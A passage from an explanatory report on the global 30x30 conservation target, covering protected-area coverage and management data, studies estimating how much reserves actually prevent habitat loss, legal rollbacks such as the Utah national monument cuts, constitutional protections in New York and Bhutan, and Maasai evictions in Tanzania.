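Coverage also varies widely between ecosystems, which the global figures don't show. Campaign for Nature reports that protected and conserved areas include 13 percent of the world's grasslands, 12 percent of boreal forests and 3 percent of offshore and deep-sea ecosystems. It also finds that only 14 percent of threatened species have enough protected habitat.

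The annual Species Protection Report gives a more encouraging figure, a global score of 50.9 out of 100 for land vertebrates (GlobeNewswire, *Latest Global Report Reveals Major Successes and Gaps in Species Protection*, 2025). But the score covers about 34,000 species, including common ones, and gives partial credit for partly protected habitat, while the 14 percent figure counts only threatened species with enough protected habitat. The score rose by 3.1 points in a year, partly because of better reporting to the world database, so a measure based on species can also improve without anyone protecting new land.

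Fragmentation further reduces the value of the total. According to UNEP-WCMC and IUCN's *Protected Planet Report 2024*, only 8.52 percent of the world's land was both protected and connected to other reserves, slightly more than at the end of the Aichi decade.

Much less is known about how people manage these places. Target 3 calls for effective management, and Klimmek et al. (2026) explain that an effective area has to be well designed and fairly governed. Yet fewer than 7 percent of protected and conserved areas have a reported assessment of their management. By 2024, 177 countries and territories had reported at least one assessment, but a country with thousands of reserves is counted even if it has reported on only one. The monitoring centre's separate database of these assessments received no new records for the October 2025 or spring 2026 releases, according to Protected Planet's *May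 2026 update of the WDPCA and GD-PAME* (2026).

Because assessments are missing, nobody can tell from the official records how much of the 18.45 percent meets the target's own standard. A reserve without a recorded assessment may still be well run. Its managers may do good work and never fill in the forms, or they may assess the reserve without sending the results to Cambridge.

The records are even sparser at sea, where assessed reserves covered only 1.3 percent of the ocean in 2024. Separate assessments of marine reserves put the effectively protected share at about 3.5 percent of the ocean, roughly a third of the official coverage. More than 80 percent of the European Union's marine protected areas only weakly restrict human activity, according to Down To Earth's *Protected areas expanding fast but failing to halt nature loss, studies warn*, and many marine reserves allow industrial fishing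 and bottom trawling. Mongabay's *30x30 conservation target* page reported in November 2026 that an audit had found Europe's marine protected areas were failing.

### Why area targets favour cheap land

Planners who solve the minimum-set problem look for the cheapest land that gives every species enough habitat. A government that wants only to reach 30 percent has an easier problem:

minimise Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ

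subject to Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ ≥ 0.3A

The cost cᵢ and the choice xᵢ mean the same as before, aᵢ is the area of parcel i, and A is the area of the whole country. There are no longer requirements for individual species, so the government can rank its land by cost per square kilometre and protect the cheapest first until it reaches 30 percent.

Suppose protecting a square kilometre of desert costs a country 100 dollars a year in lost income, and a square kilometre of lowland forest costs 2,000. A government that needs to protect another 10,000 square kilometres would lose one million dollars a year by choosing desert or 20 million by choosing forest, and its coverage would rise by the same amount either way. The clauses of Target 3 without figures do little to change this.

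Governments do tend to protect land of this kind. Sykes and colleagues call it well known that coverage is higher on land with less commercial value for farming or mining. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia’s protected areas* reports that 9.4 percent of Ethiopia's land is protected, but that coverage of individual ecoregions ranges from 0 to 43 percent. The gaps are mostly in accessible places with more farms and more people. At sea, critics have accused some nations of putting large, strict reserves around remote overseas territories, far from the waters those nations use, as Jarvis (2026) reports. Area targets can't be the only cause, because governments were choosing remote land long before anyone had agreed on a percentage.

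Changing the definition of conserved land costs a government even less than protecting a desert, because it can report existing farmland, forests or army ranges without compensating anyone or employing rangers. Governments also have little reason to report that a project has ended. The University of Kent's *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation* describes a study in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* that found conservation projects often remain in progress reports after losing their funding or quietly stopping. The monitoring centre removes areas that are no longer conserved, but only after someone reports the change.

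### OECMs and conservation by communities

People who want a broader definition have a good argument too. Some communities have looked after forests and fishing grounds for generations without calling them protected areas. Leaving these places out makes the official figure too low and suggests that only governments conserve nature. A government that doesn't know about a community's forest may let a mining company dig there, or turn it into a park and restrict the people who kept it standing.

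The planning models also support this argument, because they estimate how much habitat species need in total, whatever its legal status. If a village keeps hunters and loggers out of a sacred grove, the animals in it benefit just as they would in a state reserve.

OECMs were meant to bring such places into the count, but governments have used them unevenly. By June 2026, only 17 of 248 countries and territories had any in the database, and Canada accounted for 14.5 percent of their area. In August, OECMs contributed 1.1 percentage points of coverage on land and 0.2 at sea. There were 7,432 on land, compared with the 820 that *Global status and emerging contribution of other effective area-based conservation measures* (2024) had examined less than two years earlier.

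That analysis found some support for the hope that the OECM category would extend recognition beyond government reserves. In the countries that reported OECMs, several parties shared responsibility for 40.9 percent of them, compared with 2.5 percent of the protected areas. Almost 30 percent of the OECMs also overlapped with Key Biodiversity Areas, so not all of them were on land with little conservation value. These results cover only the early sites, and the thousands that governments have added since may differ.

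The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity wants governments to recognise Indigenous and traditional territories as a separate route to the target, equal to protected areas and OECMs, according to *Achieving 30x30* by IIED, a research institute in London. IIED says this would require clear reporting procedures, legal recognition of communities' land rights, and a way to deal with existing parks that overlap their territories.

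Campaign for Nature estimates that these territories could cover more than a third of the world's land. If governments counted all of them, they would pass 30 percent immediately, without creating any new reserves and perhaps without giving any community title to its land. If governments had to recognise a community's rights before counting its territory, each new database entry would at least record a real change, because the residents could then go to court to keep out a mine or a plantation.

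Communities may also decline to take part. Sykes and colleagues note that some people who look after conserved land lack the means to report it, and others are wary of telling governments about it.

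## Comparisons of protected and unprotected land

The world lost 4.1 percent of its protected forest and 12.2 percent of all its forest between 2001 and 2018, according to satellite maps analysed in *What is Threatening Forests in Protected Areas?* (Wade, Austin and colleagues, 2020). The loss outside reserves was about 14 percent. Protection does not necessarily account for the whole 10-point difference because, as Wade and colleagues point out, governments tend to put reserves where few people want to clear the land. A forest on a steep mountainside two days from the nearest road will probably still be standing in twenty years whether or not anyone declares it a park.

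The effect of a reserve is the difference between what happened there and what would have happened without protection (the counterfactual). People often leave out the counterfactual because nobody can observe it. *Protected Areas’ Impacts on Brazilian Amazon Deforestation* gives two examples. Some people call Costa Rica's parks a success because forest still covers nearly all of them, but that forest might have survived anyway. Others concluded that reserves in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, weren't viable because they had lost so much forest, but they might have lost even more without protection.

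### How matching works

Suppose a country's reserves lose 2 percent of their forest in ten years, while all its other land loses 10 percent. The gap is 8 percentage points. Researchers then compare the reserves only with unprotected land that has similar slopes, rainfall and distance from roads, and find that this land lost 4 percent. Protection therefore prevented a loss of 2 percentage points, and the other 6 points of the gap come from where the government put the reserves.

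Protection cut the expected loss from 4 percent of the forest to 2 percent. Some studies would report this as 2 percent of the forest saved and others as a 50 percent reduction in loss, so the same result can sound small or large.

To do this for thousands of places, researchers divide the land into plots, often squares one kilometre across. Each plot has two possible outcomes, the loss with protection and the loss without it, and only one of them ever happens. Matching fills in the missing outcome with the loss on a similar unprotected plot:

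effect of protection = (1/N) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Yₘ₍ᵢ₎)

Here N is the number of protected plots, Yᵢ is the loss on protected plot i, and Yₘ₍ᵢ₎ is the loss on the unprotected plot that most resembles it. A negative result means that protection reduced the loss.

The main difficulty is deciding which plots count as similar. Researchers list factors that affect both where governments create reserves and where people clear land, such as elevation, population and travel time to a city. Few plots match on every factor, so many researchers combine the list into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a plot with those characteristics lies in a reserve, and pair protected and unprotected plots with similar scores. Then they check that the two groups are alike on average.

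If there are records from before the reserve existed, researchers can also compare changes over time, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a forest was losing 1 percent a year before it became a park and 0.5 percent afterwards, while similar unprotected forest went from 1 percent to 0.9. The loss rate fell by 0.5 percentage points in the park and 0.1 in the other forest, so the park's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.4 points a year. This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two forests, even unmeasured ones. It assumes that both would have followed the same trend if the park had not been created, and it is little use for many old parks because they predate the satellite records.

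### Forest loss

In 2008 Kwaw Andam and colleagues used matching to estimate how much forest Costa Rica's protected areas had saved between 1960 and 1997. They found that people would have cleared about 10 percent of the protected forest had it not been protected. The conventional comparison with other land overstated the amount saved by more than 65 percent. *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes* summarises a later study of 147 countries by Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff, in which matching reduced the apparent effect of protection in about 80 percent of them.

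More recent national studies mostly find modest benefits. The table gives results from *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation*, which collects several evaluations, and from *Effects of spatial autocorrelation and sampling design*, a study of Colombia.

| Place | Period | Forest saved by protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Amazon | 2000–2008 | About 2 percent | *Emerging Evidence* |
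| Costa Rica | 2000–2005 | 0.9 to 1.2 percent | *Emerging Evidence* |
| Indonesia | 2000–2012 | 1.1 percent | *Emerging Evidence* |
| Chile | 1986–2011 | 4 to 5 percent compared with private land, none compared with public land | *Emerging Evidence* |
| Colombia | 15 years | 1.1 percent (a loss of 1.5 percent instead of 2.6) | *Effects of spatial autocorrelation* |

Estimates for individual Indonesian parks vary widely around the average, from 5.3 percent of forest saved to 3.4 percent more lost than on similar land. In Chile, the estimated effect depends on what would have happened to the reserves without protection. If the government would have kept the land in public ownership anyway, the reserves should be compared with other public land, and that comparison shows that protection changed very little.

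### The 73 percent figure

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) give a much worse figure in *Mixed effectiveness of global protected areas in resisting habitat loss*. They used satellite images with 30-metre resolution to map cropland, pasture, buildings and cleared forest inside 162,146 reserves, and reported that 73 percent of the reserves had lost habitat between 2003 and 2019.

That figure doesn't test whether protection works, because it includes no unprotected land for comparison. A reserve with one small clearing also counts the same as one that farmers have destroyed. The altered land covered 1.14 million square kilometres, or 5.55 percent of the reserves' total area.

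Some of that land may have been altered long before 2003. Li and colleagues attribute 32 percent of the lost habitat, about 366,000 square kilometres, to cropland. They also report that cropland covered 1.74 percent of the reserves in 2019, or about 358,000 square kilometres. The two figures are so close that the "loss" seems to include fields that people farmed before the reserves existed.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues properly tested the effect of protection by matching about 1.05 million sample squares inside reserves with similar unprotected squares. Habitat loss was 4.2 percentage points lower in the reserves, a reduction of about a third. Protection worked best against cropland, cutting its spread by about half, and worst against pasture, cutting its spread by 9 percent. The study therefore found that reserves prevented substantial damage, although the 73 percent figure alone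 could suggest that they had failed.

The 34 percent reduction in forest loss found by matching also warrants some caution. When Li and colleagues compared reserves before and after their creation, they found that protection slowed the spread of buildings but generally did not reduce the area of forest that people cleared. The two methods make different assumptions, and their disagreement suggests that some of the benefit found by matching may come from unmeasured differences between the plots.

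Results also look worse when researchers include grassland and other open country. *A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas* (Geldmann, Manica and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 12,000 reserves with matched land outside them between 1995 and 2010. It measured human pressure with census figures, crop data and satellite images of farmland and night-time lights (World Economic Forum, *Protected nature reserves are still threatened by humans in 150 countries*, 2019). On average, pressure rose at least as fast in the reserves as on the matched land, and in the tropics farming spread faster inside the reserves. Forest reserves did better than similar unprotected forest, as most of the other studies also found. Evaluations based only on trees may therefore make protected areas as a whole look more effective than they are.

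### Birds and mammals

In 2022, Hannah Wauchope and colleagues studied how 1,506 protected areas had affected 27,055 waterbird populations, comparing protected and unprotected populations before and after each reserve began. Some populations did better under protection and others did worse. Birds were more likely to benefit where managers ran the reserve for waterbirds or their habitat. Simpler methods, which compared only before with after or only inside with outside, gave the wrong answer for 37 to 50 percent of the populations.

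Finnish researchers found a similar mixture of results in *Mixed effects of a national protected area network*, which follows 638 species over four decades. Only a small proportion clearly benefited, mostly by declining more slowly inside reserves than outside. But 426 of the 638 species were phytoplankton, microscopic organisms that drift in water. A park boundary does little to stop fertiliser flowing into a lake from farms upstream, so the low success rate may be a poor guide to how reserves affect birds or mammals.

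The best result for animals comes from Cristiano, Pillay and colleagues (2025), in *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions*. They compared maps of where 483 mammal species lived in the 1970s and 1980s with maps from around 2015. They divided the land into squares of about 100 square kilometres, counted how many species had vanished from each, and adjusted for elevation, slope, population, travel time to cities, type of natural environment and land use.

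Squares that governments had protected since the 1970s lost 10.3 percent of their species, compared with 20.7 percent for similar squares that were never protected. Squares that became protected later lost 15.8 percent. Cristiano and colleagues conclude that reserves need a long time to have their full effect. They may be right, but the newer reserves would look worse even if they were just as good, because a reserve created in 2005 could not have prevented losses in 1985.

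The group with the longest protection also includes only reserves that still existed at the end. Reserves that governments had abolished were counted in another group, so the longest-protected group looks somewhat better than the average for all land promised protection in 1970.

The maps are another weakness, because experts drew them decades apart and some apparent losses may reflect better information about where a species lives. The sample covers only about 8 percent of land mammal species. It includes about half of the species at a typical place in sub-Saharan Africa, but only about a tenth in Latin America and tropical Asia, where most mammal species live. Still, two statistical methods gave consistent results, and poor maps alone seem unlikely to explain a difference in local extinctions as large as twofold.

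Cristiano and colleagues also found that the share of an average species' range inside reserves rose from 5.3 to 17.5 percent, but much of the increase may be due to animals disappearing from unprotected land. If a species has 100 square kilometres of protected range and 900 unprotected, 10 percent of its range is protected. If it then dies out on 500 of the unprotected square kilometres, the share rises to 20 percent without anyone creating a reserve.

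### Nature and people in Ethiopia

Most evaluations measure what happens to forests but not to the people nearby. Sophie Jago and colleagues measured both in *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia’s protected areas*. They matched one-kilometre squares inside 63 protected areas with similar squares outside and followed them from 2000 to about 2020.

Ethiopia's national parks reduced forest loss by 25 percent, which saved about 30 square kilometres of forest. That estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1 to 59 square kilometres. The parks also prevented farmers from converting about 262 square kilometres to farmland. Less strict reserves had no measurable effect on forest loss, but they reduced conversion to farmland by 73 percent, or about 795 square kilometres.

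To measure the effect on people, Jago and colleagues used a national survey that visited the same households in 2011–12 and 2015–16. They compared 401 households within 10 kilometres of a reserve with 401 similar households farther away. By the second survey, households near reserves had enough food for about one month less each year, while the others saw almost no change. Those near reserves also became poorer in possessions, though their diets became no less varied. After statistical adjustments, the difference in adequate food was 1.23 months per household. About 3.2 million households lived that close to a reserve, so if all of them fared the same way, they had 3.9 million fewer household-months of adequate food.

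The total of 3.9 million is extrapolated a long way from 401 households. The reserves were also at least a decade old when the survey began, so it isn't obvious why hunger near them should have worsened in those years. Ethiopia had a severe drought in 2015 and 2016, and if it was worse near the reserves, part of the difference would be due to the weather. Jago and colleagues did test for hidden causes like this. A hidden cause would have to be more than nine times as strong as the land's suitability for farming, one of the factors they measured, to overturn the result. The finding is therefore hard to dismiss altogether, even if the total is rough.

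Researchers could assess 25 reserves for both nature and people. Twelve helped nature while people nearby did worse, and five helped people while nature did worse. Another five had good results for both, and three had bad results for both. Ethiopia would have to more than triple its protected land to reach 30 percent. When the researchers asked 37 Ethiopian conservation professionals for their priorities, 77 percent put improving the existing reserves first, and expansion ranked last.

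### Reserves on international borders

In *Protected areas on international borders show uneven conservation outcomes* (2026), Sreekar, Teo and colleagues asked whether reserves do worse beside a border, where smugglers, armed groups or loggers from a neighbouring country may cause trouble. They compared forest loss between 2013 and 2022 in 809 border reserves with loss in similar parts of other reserves in the same country. Loss was similar or lower in 81 percent of the border reserves and significantly higher in the other 19 percent, which lost an extra 87,657 hectares of forest.

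The comparison land was also protected, so a border reserve could lose a lot of forest and still pass if the country's other reserves lost just as much. The result therefore doesn't mean that 81 percent of border reserves work. Sreekar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing border reserves with unprotected land near the border. They had to leave out 431 reserves, mostly in small countries with too few inland reserves to compare.

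Small border reserves seemed to do best. The chance of significantly higher loss was about 7 percent for a reserve of 12 square kilometres and 39 percent for one of 22,000. Large reserves often have fewer staff and less money for their size, which could explain this. Small reserves may also appear to do better partly because they provide less data, so a real problem is less likely to reach statistical significance and the reserve is counted as performing well.

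### Why some reserves work better

Funding seems to affect how well protected areas work. In Ethiopia, reserves with larger budgets for their size did more for nature, though people nearby were no better off. Madagascar has protected areas with legal status but no managers, which *Impact of protected areas on deforestation in Madagascar from 2000 to 2023* (Ramiandrisoa, Bédécarrats and colleagues, 2026) calls "orphan" areas. These probably achieve little.

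In India, a partial comparison is possible because only some of the reserves where tigers live receive extra protection. According to *Climate co-benefits of tiger conservation*, the 45 with extra protection lost an average of 309 hectares of forest each between 2001 and 2020, compared with 408 hectares for the other 117. But the uncertainty ranges for those averages overlap, and the averages don't adjust for differences between the reserves. Governments may also give more money to famous parks that are easier to protect, so studies of budgets probably overstate what an extra ranger would achieve elsewhere.

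Strict rules help less consistently. In the matched comparison by Li and colleagues, strict nature reserves did best and national parks did well, but wilderness areas, which are also strict, were disappointing. Less strict reserves kept out cropland better, as they also did in Ethiopia. An unenforced ban on farming may be less effective than a looser rule that local people accept.

Local control can help protect land. Li and colleagues found that protected areas on Indigenous territories resisted habitat loss better than strict reserves. Areas conserved by other local communities did worst of the four types compared, so local control isn't enough by itself. European Scientist's *Protected areas do not effectively safeguard against human encroachment* describes how creating a reserve can backfire. The government may weaken residents' land rights, leaving them without the authority to turn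 away outsiders and companies. If it doesn't send rangers to replace them, the forest may end up less protected than before.

How much a reserve can save also depends on how threatened the land was. According to *Evaluating Interactions of Forest Conservation Policies on Avoided Deforestation*, well-enforced reserves prevent more clearing where the threat is higher, and studies in Costa Rica and Brazil found the largest effects near roads and cities. A perfectly guarded reserve in an empty desert may add to a country's protected area but prevent almost no damage. The greater effect in threatened areas depends on enforcement, though. Li and colleagues found no significant effect worldwide for reserves near cities, perhaps because governments often fail to enforce the rules where people most want to break them.

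### Damage that moves next door

If a park stops a farmer from clearing one valley, the farmer may clear the next valley instead. Researchers call this leakage or displacement, and it can make a reserve look more effective at preventing clearing than it is.

Suppose a reserve of 1,000 square kilometres loses 20 square kilometres of forest but would have lost 40 without protection. Protection has prevented 20 square kilometres of clearing inside the reserve. If it also led farmers to clear an extra 10 square kilometres just outside the boundary, the net saving is 10, or 1 percent of the reserve's area.

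Comparing the reserve with the land next to it makes the error larger. If the neighbouring land is also 1,000 square kilometres and would have lost 40, it now loses 50. A researcher who compares the reserve's 2 percent loss with its neighbour's 5 percent will conclude that protection saved 3 percent, three times the true figure. To avoid this, Jago and colleagues excluded all land within 10 kilometres of a reserve when they looked for matching squares. This makes the comparison more accurate, but it doesn't measure how much damage had moved into the excluded strip.

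Evidence is mixed on how often reserves displace habitat loss onto surrounding land. Andam and colleagues found negligible displacement in Costa Rica. In the humid forests of eastern Madagascar, Sébastien Desbureaux and colleagues estimated that reserves cut deforestation by 20 percent, but their unpublished work on the same forests found that some of the clearing had moved to the surrounding land (Ramiandrisoa and colleagues describe both results). Li and colleagues found that habitat loss worldwide was highest within two kilometres outside reserve boundaries. This could be displacement, but people may also have settled there for other reasons, such as jobs in tourism or a road to the park gate.

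Reserves may also help wildlife on nearby land. In the mammal study, unprotected land within 10 kilometres of a reserve lost 16.8 percent of its species, less than land farther away. Animals may have spread out from the reserves, although Cristiano and colleagues warn that neighbouring places tend to have similar habitats anyway.

All these studies test for displacement only near the boundary. If a park keeps out a company that grows palm oil for export, the company may clear forest on another island or in another country, where none of these methods would detect it.

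### What the comparisons miss

Matching can adjust only for what someone has measured. Two forests may have the same slope, rainfall and distance from a city, but one may have a village council that has kept loggers out for generations. If governments tend to create parks where people already look after the forest, matching will overestimate the parks' effect, because part of the difference comes from work like the council's. Matching can also underestimate the effect if governments protect the places they expect loggers to enter next.

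The Ethiopian researchers matched land by its forest cover and population in 2000, when most of the reserves already existed. If a park had kept its forest standing since 1970, they would have compared it with unprotected land that had stayed just as forested without a park. This would miss some of the park's benefit before 2000, so they expect their estimates to be too low.

Milanesi, Chiarucci and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology to identify ecologically matching areas*, point out that most matching methods ignore where plots lie in relation to one another. These methods may match a large park with hundreds of squares scattered across a country. Each square may be a good match, but a bear can't live in scattered squares as it could in the park. The researchers propose searching for unprotected areas of the same size and shape as the reserve, which would make the comparison more realistic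 but leave fewer places to choose from.

Satellites can measure tree cover but reveal little about what lives beneath it. Hunters can kill nearly all the large animals in a forest without changing how it looks from above, so the forest-loss data that Sreekar and colleagues used would not record the damage. *How effective are protected areas for reducing threats to biodiversity?* (Pulido-Chadid, Virtanen and Geldmann, 2023) reports a lack of large-scale tests of whether reserves reduce hunting, overfishing or invasive species. Waterbirds are an exception among animals because volunteers have counted them at the same wetlands for decades, often since before the reserves existed. No such counts exist for most reptiles, fish and insects.

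## Records of enforcement, eviction and legal reversal

Matched comparisons mostly cover reserves that still exist, so evidence on whether reserves last must come from laws, court files and investigations of evictions. These records are less complete than satellite data, but they often show who wanted a rule changed and whom the guards removed.

### Downgrading, downsizing and degazettement

Governments can weaken a reserve's legal protection in three ways, which researchers call protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement (PADDD). Downgrading allows more human activity inside a reserve, such as road building or mining, without changing its boundary. Downsizing removes land from the reserve. Degazettement ends legal protection for the whole reserve. The US Congress downgraded Yosemite National Park in 1892 by allowing wagon roads, and downsized it by 30 percent in 1905 to make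 room for forestry and mining.

The main global count comes from Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*. They searched legal archives and consulted experts in the United States and the nine countries of the Amazon region, then added records from 66 other countries. Researchers had gathered some of those records systematically, but others came from chance finds and volunteers.

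| | World, 1892–2018 | United States, 1892–2017 | Amazon countries, 1961–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal changes enacted | 3,749 | 269 | 440 |
| Area losing protection (km²) | 519,857 | 15,555 | 154,857 |
| Area with weaker rules (km²) | 1,659,972 | 511,307 | 209,004 |
| Share tied to industrial extraction and development | 62 percent of those with a known cause | 13 percent | 83 percent |

The number of changes overstates how often governments decide to weaken protection, because 89 percent of them came from legal acts that affected several reserves at once. In the United States, 186 of the 269 changes came from a single 2016 regulation that let Native American tribes gather plants in national parks if the ecological impact was insignificant.

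The 62 percent tied to industry is 1,884 of the 3,015 changes with a known cause, or about half of all the changes on the list. Most of the 1,884 were for infrastructure, while 170 were for mining and 87 for oil and gas. Local people's land claims, settlements and subsistence accounted for another 28 percent of the changes with a known cause.

The area that lost protection equals about 2 percent of the land governments now report as protected or conserved, so most reserves seem to keep their legal status. The true figure is higher, since researchers can't get the legal documents in many countries. Where they searched the archives thoroughly, they often found many legal changes. These had affected 20 percent of Australia's land reserves and 43 percent of those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

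The count of legal reversals also depends on how strict the rules were to begin with. Bolivia permits extraction in some reserves from the day it creates them, so an oil permit there doesn't count as a reversal. A government that sets weak rules can therefore have fewer recorded reversals than one that sets strict rules and later loosens them.

About 78 percent of the dated changes took place after 1999. Governments may have become more willing to weaken reserves, but they also had far more reserves to weaken, and recent laws are easier to find. Governments later reversed 24 percent of the changes worldwide and 67 percent in the Amazon countries, but a reversal can't quickly restore forest cleared in the meantime.

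A reserve can also survive many attempts to open it to development, then lose protection to a single successful one. Congress approved oil and gas development in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in 2017, after 114 proposals had failed over 30 years.

The conservation group WWF has run the public register of these changes, PADDDtracker, since 2023. Under its rules, a park that closes because of war or lack of money doesn't count as degazetted unless its legal status also changes. A park with no guards can therefore have no recorded reversals. Golden Kroner and colleagues wanted governments to report reversals just as they report new reserves, because the official world database had no information on legal changes or their causes.

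Newer studies add detail but do not replace the 2019 total. *Protected Areas Under Threat* (2025) examines Myanmar from 1989 to 2020. A map from the National University of Singapore covers 16 regions from 2011 to 2020 and indicates that governments compensated unevenly for lost protection. Governments had offset only 5 percent of the changes in the 2019 count by protecting land elsewhere.

### The American goal and two monuments in Utah

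The United States never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but for almost four years it had its own 30 percent goal. In *Executive Order on Tackling the Climate Crisis at Home and Abroad* (2021), President Joe Biden told the Interior Secretary to recommend steps toward conserving at least 30 percent of the country's land and waters by 2030. The secretary also had to propose rules for what would count as conserved and to report on progress every year.

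President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda, and doesn't mention the 30 percent goal. Trump could end the goal without a vote in Congress because Congress had never voted for it.

The Antiquities Act of 1906 lets a president reserve federal land around "objects of historic or scientific interest", but only the smallest area needed to care for them. Bill Clinton used it to create Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument in Utah in 1996, partly to prevent coal mining. In December 2016, weeks before he left office, Barack Obama used it to create Bears Ears National Monument, also in Utah, at the urging of Native American tribes who consider the land sacred.

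| | Before December 2017 | After Trump's first cuts | After Biden's 2021 restoration | After Trump's July 2026 cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears Ears (km²) | 5,460 | 800–920 | 5,500 | 490 |
| Grand Staircase-Escalante (km²) | 7,570 | 4,050 | 7,570 | 730 |

The 2026 cuts removed about 11,800 square kilometres from the two monuments, roughly 90 percent of each. That is three quarters as much land as the federal government removed from all its reserves between 1892 and 2017. More than half of that earlier total came from Trump's first cuts to the same two monuments.

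Trump gave his reasons in the White House's *Modifying the Bears Ears National Monument* (2026). He argued that canyons and mesas are scenery, not "objects" under the act, and that rock art and old campsites are common across the American West. He added that the agencies lacked the money to care for so much land and that the country needed the region's uranium, copper and other minerals.

He also pointed out that other laws still protect much of the excluded land. All of it remains federal property, and officials must keep about 1,540 square kilometres of the former monument fit for designation as wilderness. But sixty days after the proclamation, the government opened excluded land to new mining claims, subject to existing restrictions. According to Knox (2026), in *Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante*, environmental groups told a court that people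 had already filed some claims.

Trump also ended the tribes' formal role in managing the monument by disbanding the Bears Ears Commission. He kept a fifteen-member advisory committee, which has five seats for the tribes and six for people recommended by Utah's governor. Tribal leaders told KSL that nobody had consulted them about the cuts (*Tribal leaders say they weren't consulted before Trump order*, 2026).

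Whether a president may shrink a monument has long been unsettled. The act lets presidents "declare" monuments and "reserve" land for them, but has no clause about undoing either. In 1938 the Attorney General concluded that a president couldn't abolish one. The Justice Department's *Revocation of Prior Monument Designations* (2025) rejects that opinion. The environmental group NRDC (2026) and its allies argue in their lawsuit that only Congress has this power.

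A judge paused the lawsuits against the 2017 cuts when Biden restored the boundaries, which left the main legal question undecided. On 13 October 2026 Judge Tanya Chutkan let them resume and ordered the government to give 48 hours' notice before any work that disturbs the ground. On 18 November five tribes filed two further suits (Abourezk, 2026, *Tribes sue Trump administration over efforts to shrink Utah national monuments*). At that point the smaller boundaries were still in force and the question was still undecided.

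Opponents of the monuments have used courts and Congress too. In June 2026 an appeals court revived a suit by Utah and two of its counties against Biden's restoration (Winslow 2026, *Court revives lawsuit challenging decision to expand Utah national monuments*). Utah's members of Congress tried to overturn the management plan for Grand Staircase-Escalante with a fast-track procedure but missed its deadline (Llanes 2026, *Utah lawmakers have run out of time*). In September Senator Mike Lee began the same process against the plan for Bears Ears (Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance 2026, *Senator Lee formally begins process to fast-track the destruction of Bears Ears*).

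Utah's leaders and the tribes both dislike the instability. A statement on the Utah House of Representatives' page *The State of Utah Applauds National Monuments Modifications* welcomes the cuts but says the long-term answer shouldn't depend on who is president. Utah's leaders want firm limits on the size of monuments, while the tribes want monuments that only Congress can shrink. Either rule would be more stable than the present one, under which the land has changed status three times in nine years.

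### New York's "forever wild" clause

In 1885 New York's legislature passed a law declaring that the state's forest preserve in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains should stay wild forever, but in 1893 it allowed the state to sell timber there. The following year voters approved a new constitution that required the state to keep the preserve "as wild forest lands" and banned it from selling or leasing the land or removing the timber. The preserve now covers nearly 3 million acres (about 12,000 square kilometres).

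Changing the clause requires two separately elected legislatures to pass the same amendment and a majority of the state's voters to then approve it. A constitutional convention could also propose a change, which voters would have to approve. A governor who wants to open the land to mining therefore has to spend several years persuading other politicians and then persuade the public.

The state can sue to stop a violation, and so can any citizen who notifies the attorney general and gets a court's consent. Citizen suits matter because the state itself often breaks the rule. In 1930 New York's highest court stopped the state from felling about 2,500 trees for a bobsled run for the Winter Olympics. In 2021 the same court ruled against a network of snowmobile trails that would have required cutting about 25,000 trees, counting small ones. A private conservation group brought each case.

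Voters have approved several exceptions, each for a named purpose. They allowed ski trails on three mountains and a major highway through the Adirondacks. In 2013 they allowed a mining company, NYCO Minerals, to take up to 200 acres of wilderness in exchange for at least as much land elsewhere. On the same day they approved a settlement with residents around Raquette Lake, whose land titles the state had disputed for more than a century. In 2025 they approved more sports facilities at the Olympic complex on Mount Van Hoevenberg in return for 2,500 acres of new forest.

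A company could still get what it wanted under this system, but only in public and by providing land in return. The preserve has lasted more than 130 years, probably in part because New York is wealthy and many of its voters enjoy the mountains and don't need to log them. The same clause could therefore be less effective elsewhere.

### Bhutan's forest floor

Bhutan's 2008 constitution requires the government to keep at least 60 percent of the country's land under forest cover "for all time". To amend it, a simple majority of parliament must propose the change, three quarters of all members must pass it in the next session, and the king must assent. Bhutan's voters elect most members of parliament but, unlike New York's voters, do not vote on amendments directly.

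Bhutan's constitution gives everyone the right to go to court over matters arising from it, so a citizen could in principle sue if forest cover fell below the required 60 percent. There seems to be no well-known case of this, partly because forest still covers about 70 percent of the country. The government could clear roughly 3,800 square kilometres, a tenth of Bhutan, before it breached the requirement.

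The clause contains no exceptions, and the government hasn't needed any because forest cover is well above the 60 percent minimum. The government can approve a dam, road or quarry in any particular forest as long as the national total stays above that level. Loggers can also work in forests that count toward the total. In New York, a citizen can ask a judge whether the state broke the law by felling a single tree, but a Bhutanese citizen would have to show that forest cover across the whole country had fallen below 60 percent, by which time the damage would be enormous.

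Bhutan's constitution sets a minimum for forest cover, which limits how much forest the country can lose in total but doesn't protect any particular valley, even one that contains most of what is left of a rare species. Bhutan protects about half its land through a separate system of parks and corridors, created under ordinary law.

### The Maasai of Loliondo and Ngorongoro

The Maasai, who herd cattle in northern Tanzania and southern Kenya, have lost land to conservation more than once. In 1959 the British colonial government moved them out of what became Serengeti National Park and promised that they could go on living in the neighbouring Ngorongoro highlands.

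Loliondo, which borders the park to the east, covers about 4,000 square kilometres. Since the early 1990s the government has let a company from the United Arab Emirates, Otterlo Business Corporation, organise hunting there. In June 2022 officials began marking out 1,500 square kilometres as a reserve closed to settlement and grazing. Police fired tear gas and bullets at residents who protested. Dozens of people were hurt, and a police officer died. Human Rights Watch, which interviewed displaced residents, reported in 2023 that security forces had beaten people, burned homes and seized livestock.

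The government denied evicting anyone from village land. Officials said that growing livestock herds were damaging water sources and the Serengeti wildebeest migration route, and that villagers would keep the other 2,500 square kilometres. Those concerns may be real, but they don't explain why herders had to leave while a hunting company could stay.

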